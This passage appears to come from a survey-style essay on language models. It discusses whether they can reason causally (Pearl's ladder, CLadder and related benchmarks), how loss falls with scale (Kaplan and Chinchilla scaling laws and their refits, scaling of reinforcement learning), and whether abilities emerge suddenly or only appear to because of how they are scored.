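About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, only 1.6% of those who take it survive. The weighted average is 25%, which is correct, and calculating it took only regression on ordinary records. If instead the drug raised blood pressure and nothing else influenced both treatment and survival, this adjustment would be wrong and the raw comparison of 74% with 32% would be right. Because the records could be identical in both cases, the analyst has to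 know the direction of causation to choose the right method.

The objection is therefore about the data rather than the fitting. A line fitted to the results of a randomised trial, for example, estimates the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning on the intervention rung because the system learns from the results of its own actions.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) also cites earlier work showing that data from several environments can reveal causal structure that data from one environment cannot. For example, suppose hospitals differ widely in how often they prescribe a drug, but the survival rate among treated patients is the same at every hospital, as is the rate among untreated patients. A hidden cause of both prescribing and survival would usually make those rates vary between hospitals, so their stability is some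 evidence against one. This inference assumes that some mechanisms differ between the hospitals and others do not.

### What text adds

The best reply to the theorem is that although a language model learns associations between tokens, many of those tokens are reports about interventions and counterfactuals, not just observations. One sentence would solve the puzzle about X and Y: "We set X to 1 a hundred times, and Y matched it in only fifty-two." Medical journals contain the results of trials, repair manuals contain instructions and their consequences, and historians argue about what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way.

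Pearl accepted this point in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), a September 2023 interview in Amstat News. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT began with side issues, such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it explained that the other shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, an answer Pearl graded A+.

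Pearl nonetheless denied that ChatGPT has a causal model. He said it wouldn't generalise to a problem about inoculations with the same structure, so a user would have to prompt it from scratch. The interview includes no test of this claim, and a single conversation with a 2023 system is little evidence either way. He was also doubtful about reinforcement learning, which he placed at "level one and three-fourths". In his view, a chess program can compare moves it has tried but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't. This is too strong, because modern chess programs routinely evaluate moves in positions that are new to them, although chess has fixed rules, unlike medicine.

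Researchers also disagree about whether next-token prediction can identify causes. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that next-token prediction amounts to Granger causality, which means only that earlier events help to predict later ones, as a falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it. Bai concludes that language models do not reach intervention in Pearl's sense. This argument holds for the relations between tokens, but a sentence that a model predicts by association can still correctly report what a trial found.

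Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training resembles the experimental method. A very large body of text contains many passages that differ in only a few words, and training adjusts the model according to whether those words affect what follows. Pietsch thinks this is how language models pick up causal structure without Pearl's mathematics. He adds that the structure matches the world only if the training text is "adequately chosen", and his argument depends heavily on that condition. An experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, but two passages that differ by one word may describe situations that differ in many other ways.

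### Repeating findings and making them

Pearl returned to the subject in January 2026, when Harris (2026) asked him in episode 453 of the Making Sense podcast, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, whether more data and computation would be enough for general intelligence. Pearl answered that there are "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up". He called language models a step, but said a fundamental breakthrough is still needed. In his view, they summarise models of the world that people have already written down rather than discovering them from data. Their medical knowledge, for instance, comes from doctors who have already interpreted the hospital records.

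He gave a fuller account in an interview with The Peterman Post, *Turing Award Winner*, where he said that language models don't violate the restrictions of the ladder. This is compatible with his 2023 statement that those restrictions no longer hold for text, because the theorem limits what anyone can conclude from raw observations, and an article about smoking and cancer isn't a raw observation. Pearl proposes testing whether a system can work as an automated scientist when given raw data about patients and some experiments to run, but no access to articles on the internet. He thinks current language models would fail.

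This test combines two separate difficulties. Without background knowledge, neither people nor machines can work out cause and effect from passive records, and Pearl said that a language model explaining raw data would be "in the same difficulty as you are". Human scientists also read the literature before they design an experiment. A test that withheld the literature would be harder than a scientist's job, although Pearl could reply that babies learn which toys make a noise without reading anything.

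Researchers still disagree about whether a model can use the causal knowledge it gained from text to make new discoveries. It would have to choose sensible assumptions for an unfamiliar dataset, design an experiment that distinguishes between the remaining explanations, and reach a correct conclusion that nobody had published. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model would have both assumptions and experimental results to work from. But answering questions from medical textbooks doesn't show that a model can do it. Pearl sees no obstacle to reaching general intelligence by combining a language model's strengths with his formal methods for interventions and counterfactuals.

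### Learning to experiment by watching

A system might learn how to experiment without experimenting during training. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first tried out the variables in a small artificial world and then used what it had found to reach a goal. When the agents first acted for themselves, after training, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. They also applied the expert's strategy to new combinations of variables.

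This doesn't contradict the theorem. The strategy of trying each lever, seeing what moves, and then pulling the one that works is the same in every such world, so a network can learn it by fitting actions to the experimental results that came before them. The agent then gets the causal facts about a new world from its own experiments there. In the puzzle about X and Y, an agent that had learned the strategy would set X to 1 several times and watch Y.

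In a more complex visual environment, explanations of what the experiments showed also helped the agents learn. With explanations, the agents could tell the relevant feature from an irrelevant one even when the training set never separated the two. Language models could also extend an intervention strategy to new cases, given a few worked examples with explanations and reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues think active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and they leave open whether their results would hold without the simplifying assumptions of their environments. They also expect further training through action to give language models more robust strategies. Many current systems receive such training, so an argument that covers only passive prediction leaves out part of how those systems learn.

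### Calculating what would have happened

Miller and colleagues studied whether small networks can work out counterfactuals. Each problem came from an equation y = βx + u, where β is an unknown slope and u is everything else that affected y in that case. The network received several pairs of x and y, one of them marked, and a different value of x. It had to predict what y would have been in the marked case if x had taken that different value.

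Suppose the pairs show that the slope is 2, and the marked case is x = 3, y = 7. The equation accounts for 6, so u must be 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that knew the slope but forgot about u would answer 10. In general,

y′ = y + β(x′ − x),

where x′ and y′ are the counterfactual values.

A 12-layer transformer with GPT-2's design came close to the lowest possible error on problems it had not seen. Three older designs, which read their input one item at a time, also learned the task, but the transformer needed fewer examples in the prompt. A transformer without attention layers did no better than always guessing the average, apparently because it couldn't copy the relevant values from earlier in the prompt. Training on more varied problems reduced the error, even on problems drawn from a different distribution.

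These networks learned a procedure, since the slope and the leftover u changed from problem to problem. But their training data included the correct counterfactual answers, and every problem had the same causal structure. The task was also unusually easy because y, x and the slope determine u exactly. In the drug example, a patient who died untreated may or may not have been resistant, so the best possible answer is a probability.

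### Causal benchmarks

It is hard to test whether a full-sized language model is inferring an answer or recalling it. To make recall less useful, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, a benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three rungs. They generated the questions from explicit causal diagrams with invented probabilities, and used nonsense words in some so that familiar facts would not help. GPT-4 got about 62% right, where guessing would get about half. Its score rose to about 70% when the prompt led it through the formal steps of causal inference, so it had learned something about the method but applied it unreliably.

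*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, September 2026) reviews newer tests. Advanced models do very well on CRASS, a set of simple counterfactual questions, and on choosing between possible causes in a few sentences of text. Their accuracy falls sharply on CRAB, where they must judge how strongly several causes contributed to an event described in a long passage. GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, perhaps because writers signal causes with words like "therefore" and seldom mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often answered that the passage contained too little information when it contained enough.

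These results don't show that language models lack causal reasoning altogether, or that their causal reasoning is robust. Many of the evaluations in the review used models from 2023 to 2025, so their scores don't measure the strongest systems of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues also point out that most benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, news or common knowledge, and few test interventions. A model can correctly answer a multiple-choice question about a familiar event just by remembering the answer.

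A good causal benchmark should also include questions that the evidence can't settle. Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* includes "wise refusal" among its measures on each rung, and varies how hard the user pushes for a particular answer. A careful model that has only records of cases where X was 1 should say that it can't tell what would happen to Y if somebody set X to 1.

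### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the gap between how well the agent does and how well the best possible policy would do. If the agent always acts optimally, the causal model it has learned is exact.

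For example, an agent might have to bet on whether Y will be 0 or 1 after somebody has set X to 1. If X causes Y, the best agent always bets on 1, even when a bet on 0 would pay ten times as much. If a hidden coin normally sets both X and Y, the best agent takes the bet with the larger prize. By varying the prizes, an observer can work out the value of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) that the agent's choices imply. With enough different changes like setting X to 1, the observer can recover the whole causal model from the agent's behaviour. The agent must therefore contain the information in that model, though perhaps not in the form of a diagram.

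The proof needs strong assumptions. The changes must include many different interventions on the variables that matter to the agent's goal, and the agent must adapt its decisions to each of them. The agent's decisions must not alter those variables. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because if one decision were always best, the agent could choose it without learning cause and effect. Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers only the parts of the environment that affect the goal.

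The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned. It is not evidence that curve fitting produces robust agents, but if a fitted network were robust to a wide enough range of changes, the way it was trained would be no reason to deny that it had a causal model. Real tests cover far fewer changes than the theorem requires, so a language model that handles some of them well may have an accurate causal model of one part of a subject and only associations for the rest.

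## Measurements of how error falls with scale

None of the theorems so far predicts how much a real network improves as it gets bigger, so researchers have to measure it. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss on text it has not seen, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Fitting this formula is itself a regression, with each finished training run as a data point.

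### The first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor has the same proportional effect on L at any model size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Similar laws held for data and computation. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

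Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra computation to train bigger models. With ten times the computation, a developer would train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Many developers roughly followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the earlier result partly to the schedule for shrinking the steps of gradient descent as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov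 (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement in tiny transformers just by changing which parameters they counted.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

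### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their runs, where D is the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text.

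For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, which brings the total predicted loss, including the first term, to about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs a hundred times the computation. Its predicted loss is about 1.81. These losses correspond to an average probability for the true next token of about 14% for Chinchilla and 16% for the larger model, compared with about 18% for a perfect predictor. (The averages are geometric means because the loss averages logarithms.) This small gain in probability removes about half of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid.

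The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the same kind of formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published exponents had been rounded too coarsely. The table compares the two formulas.

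| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, but their predictions diverge as the models grow. For the largest model, the 2022 formula predicts a loss slightly below what the 2024 formula gives for a perfect predictor. The practical advice held up better. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while their own published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that one ratio works for very different compute budgets because the exponents for parameters and data are nearly equal, so the budget almost cancels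 out of the calculation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

Other work has found the formula unreliable for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions of large runs from small ones got worse as the gap in computation grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves seen a slight curve where the formula required a straight line, so forecasts based on small models differed from those based on large ones. Barkeshli and colleagues accept that loss follows a power law when only parameters or only data vary, but say the combined formula has little theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives.

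### Why the curve is a power law

A theory that explains the curve could help predict how far it will continue. One group of theories starts from the dimension of the data. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function by dividing the space of inputs into N patches. In d dimensions, halving the width of every patch takes 2ᵈ times as many patches, so if the error is proportional to the width, it falls as N^(−1/d). Data with more dimensions therefore give a flatter curve. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a rough version in which the exponent is the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

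Another group assumes that a model learns many separate skills, some of which come up much more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34 and a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.34. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this total falls as the model grows, with the same exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

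Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives a similar law for the amount of data. In the simplest version of his model, a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up. After t encounters, the chance that the next situation is unfamiliar is

Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵗ,

where pₖ is the probability of situation k. If all situations are equally likely, this falls exponentially. If their frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+a), it falls as a power of t with exponent a/(1+a). Putting in a = 0.34 gives 0.25, which is fairly close to the data exponent of 0.28 in the 2022 formula. But the 2024 constants give a predicted exponent of 0.26 against a fitted one of 0.37, so the apparent success of the theory depends on which fit one uses.

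Novikov's learner only recognises situations it has met before and cannot generalise, yet its learning curve follows a power law. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur and doesn't reveal how the learner works. This matters for the dispute over curve fitting because it means a smooth scaling law is compatible with both a system that memorises and one that learns general procedures.

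A more recent theory explains the fall in error by how networks store information. A transformer represents each token as a list of at most a few thousand numbers, but it has to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens and many more concepts. A list of m numbers allows only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. These overlaps cause errors, and when many directions share the space evenly, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that doubling m halved the loss in small artificial networks, across a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of openly available language models fitted the same pattern.

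Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this to the other exponents. They argue that loss also falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, because the layers average out one another's errors. A network that is twice as wide and twice as deep has about eight times the parameters and half the loss from limited size, so the exponent for parameters is one third. They also get one third for data, because softmax makes the gradients fade as predictions approach the right probabilities. If parameters and data both grow with the square root of computation, the avoidable loss falls as computation to the power −1/6. Halving it then takes 64 times as much computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much.

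These theories can't all be complete. Liu and Gore think the exponents barely depend on the details of the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as context grows. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results for small models trained on two collections of text.

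Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence against simple versions of both views. They trained transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though the data contained none, so power-law data are not necessary. But when they trained models on increasingly simplified imitations of language, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a universal value. If the text determines the exponents, better data could make the curve steeper, whereas on Liu and Gore's account a steeper curve probably requires a different kind of network.

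### Loss and ability

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step in an argument, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token in those cases from 10% to 90%. This huge gain in ability would lower the average loss by only about 0.002, less than 2% of the improvement in the worked example. A much larger drop could come entirely from better guesses about style and punctuation.

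In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth while giving no indication of the specific technologies behind it. Chinchilla's results suggest that lower loss tends to bring better performance, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve or whether any will appear suddenly. A scaling law also doesn't show that a model is intelligent, since Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main results with two-layer transformers that could process only 100 tokens at a time.

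The constant term measures how unpredictable text is, not how well an average person or an expert predicts it. A model that reached it would predict text as well as anything could, including the next line of an unfamiliar proof, and would surpass people at many things. A model could also match skilled people across most intellectual work with a loss still well above the constant term. Nobody knows what loss that would take, so extending the curve does not give a date for highly capable AI.

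### Text, money and power

The laws give a sense of how much text and computation further progress by the same route would require. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one of their methods that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens. That is about 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and training would take about 30,000 times as much computation. Good text was already scarce enough in 2022 that Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

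In a position paper, Liu and Gore argue that people worry too much about the supply of text. They hypothesize that the loss keeps falling because gradient descent takes more steps, and that once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could take those steps on text the model has already seen. Most of the runs behind the scaling laws used each piece of text about once, so they provide little evidence about what happens after many repeats. Better text may also reduce the amount needed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found models trained on higher-quality data do best with fewer tokens per parameter.

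Money and electricity are harder to reuse. If a training run costs $100 million and draws 20 megawatts, then by Liu and Gore's rule, halving its avoidable loss with the same chips, methods and training time would cost $6.4 billion and draw about 1,300 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Halving it again would cost about $410 billion. A developer who relied on computation alone would soon run out of money. Cheaper chips help, as do better training methods, which can lower the whole curve without changing its exponent.

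Developers have changed how they use training computation as well as making pretraining runs bigger, and much of the change has been towards reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. Total computation is therefore a poor guide to progress when developers also change how they use it.

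### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning at first used little computation compared with pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was only 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure and a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation from OpenAI's o1 model to o3. Growth like this can't last long without much larger total budgets, because an increase of about 27 times from 3.75% would bring reinforcement learning level with pretraining.

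Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what the extra computation achieves. They trained models mainly on maths problems with checkable answers and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The first 10,000 GPU-hours raise its score to 45%, the next 90,000 raise it to about 57%, and another 900,000 add less than 3 points.

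Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. So for a given model, method and set of problems, the gains level off. No score can exceed 100%, so some levelling is unavoidable, but the best method's fitted ceiling was only about 61%.

However, the ceiling is specific to a training setup, and developers can raise it by changing the setup. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write longer chains of thought slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, although a larger model takes more computation to pretrain.

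The later paper *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, well beyond the computation most research groups can afford. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, fits about as well as the S-shaped curve, which makes the plateau harder to locate. Both formulas forecast maths results reliably up to about twice the computation used to fit them, but forecast coding and planning less reliably. Neither fit establishes what a hundred times more computation would do.

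These scores also come from problems similar to the ones used in training. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs that updated the model on small batches of problems, scores on the held-back problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. Larger batches avoided this, and the best method also improved steadily on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But a computer can check answers to competition maths, and the curves do not show how much the same training would help with work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

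## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing one model may give little warning of what the next can do. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps reflect sudden changes in the models and how many come from the scoring method.

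### The reported jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper says that nobody could therefore predict such an ability just by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at 68 billion. On the MMLU exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

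Results on the Word in Context test also bear on whether existing methods lack some essential idea. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers thought the design of the network or the next-token objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a change. A flat curve therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a fundamental limit, although this example doesn't show that every flat curve will eventually rise.

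The size at which an ability appears can change, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's later LLaMA family beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU, despite being trained with less computation.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a model can improve steadily while its score jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

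| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model's success rate rises from one in ten in the first row to nine in ten in the last. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, it would get only one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

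A smooth scaling law can produce the same effect. If the loss on each of these tokens is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ) and all ten a probability of e^(−10ℓ). Halving the loss therefore changes the accuracy on whole answers to its square root. If every tenfold increase in parameters halved the loss, a series of models, each ten times larger than the last, could score 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

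Multiple-choice tests are all-or-nothing in another way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.34 gets no credit, and a slightly larger model that reverses those probabilities gets full credit. The average score over many questions jumps only if many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

### Testing the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave two arithmetic tasks to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and scores improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on strict accuracy. Accuracy also fell with the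 length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the reported jumps. Using an automatic measure, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. That percentage depends partly on how often tasks use each metric, so it is weaker evidence than rescoring the same outputs. They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps would probably appear by chance.

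Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and their gradual improvement became abrupt when success was scored as getting every character in a set right.

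The case that scoring created the jumps is strong for arithmetic. The image experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created all the others, and Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities. Their paper doesn't settle the worry about unpredictable abilities, though an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggested that it perhaps could. Wei and colleagues had already found six BIG-Bench tasks on which small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance, and they noted that the improvement did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

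### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese versions. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

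Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The average probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better), did improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If it puts all its confidence in one of four options at random, it averages 1.5. If it gives each option a probability of 0.25, it gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Becoming less confident is enough to halve the score, and before the threshold Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75. This complicates a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

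This is good evidence that continuous scoring doesn't remove every threshold, although the scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The continuous measures covered only the exams, not the maths problems. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models. A developer who had seen only the flat part of the curve could not have known where that part would end.

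Part of the change on the exams may come from models learning the multiple-choice format, but scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions matters more.

### Runs that fall into two groups

Most scaling studies train one model at each size because training is expensive. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

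Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But someone who trains one model at each size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. In the experiment, the most common score jumped while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

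One sudden change came with depth. Single-layer networks never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs did not succeed until networks were well above this minimum size. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so scoring did not create the split.

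They found a similar split in a Qwen language model with 500 million parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still failed to give valid answers, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored about 25% or higher in every run. The split was therefore mostly between runs that had learned to name one of the four options and runs that hadn't, and is weak evidence about knowledge of the subjects.

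Another experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. As with Marcus's network trained on even numbers, the training examples fitted more than one rule. For "The unicorn that can sing has moved", the correct rule gives "Has the unicorn that can sing moved?", while a cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, gives "Can the unicorn that sing has moved?" Most six-layer models got every test sentence right, but some followed the cruder rule and got every one wrong. Because the rule they learned varied from run to run, one trained network is weak evidence about what regression can or can't learn.

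*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites evidence that training can be extremely sensitive to its starting point. In that work, changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing an entirely new set of random weights. Havlík argues that emergence is real and that the dispute over metrics does not address what it is, because abilities belong to the whole network rather than to individual neurons. But a property of a whole system can change gradually and predictably, as the temperature of a gas does.

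The evidence for two groups is strong in small models. Training a leading model hundreds of times would cost too much, so it is uncertain how many of the famous jumps this explains.

### Why regression allows both

Regression can produce both smooth and abrupt changes, so none of this settles whether a model is "only" doing regression. Suppose the data follow y = |x| at points spread evenly around zero. The best straight line is flat and always predicts the average. Two ReLU units reproduce the data exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The improvement with size is sudden, even though both models are fitted functions.

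Change can also be abrupt during training. If the true rule is y = x and the model is y = wx, gradient descent starting near w = 0 makes its fastest progress at the beginning. If the model is instead written as y = abx, with a and b both starting at 0.001, the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so at first neither moves much. With very small steps, the product ab stays below 0.1 for nearly three quarters of the time it takes to reach 0.9, then rises quickly.

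In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report that statistics about its words shifted abruptly during training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence about large models, because it comes from one tiny network and concerns training time rather than model size. Some of the measures may also be open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, because a word is correct only if every letter is right.

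Other work gives better evidence that some jumps are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, cites sharp transitions during single training runs. These appear in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and internal representations. The review concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the internal mechanism.

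### Forecasts and practical use

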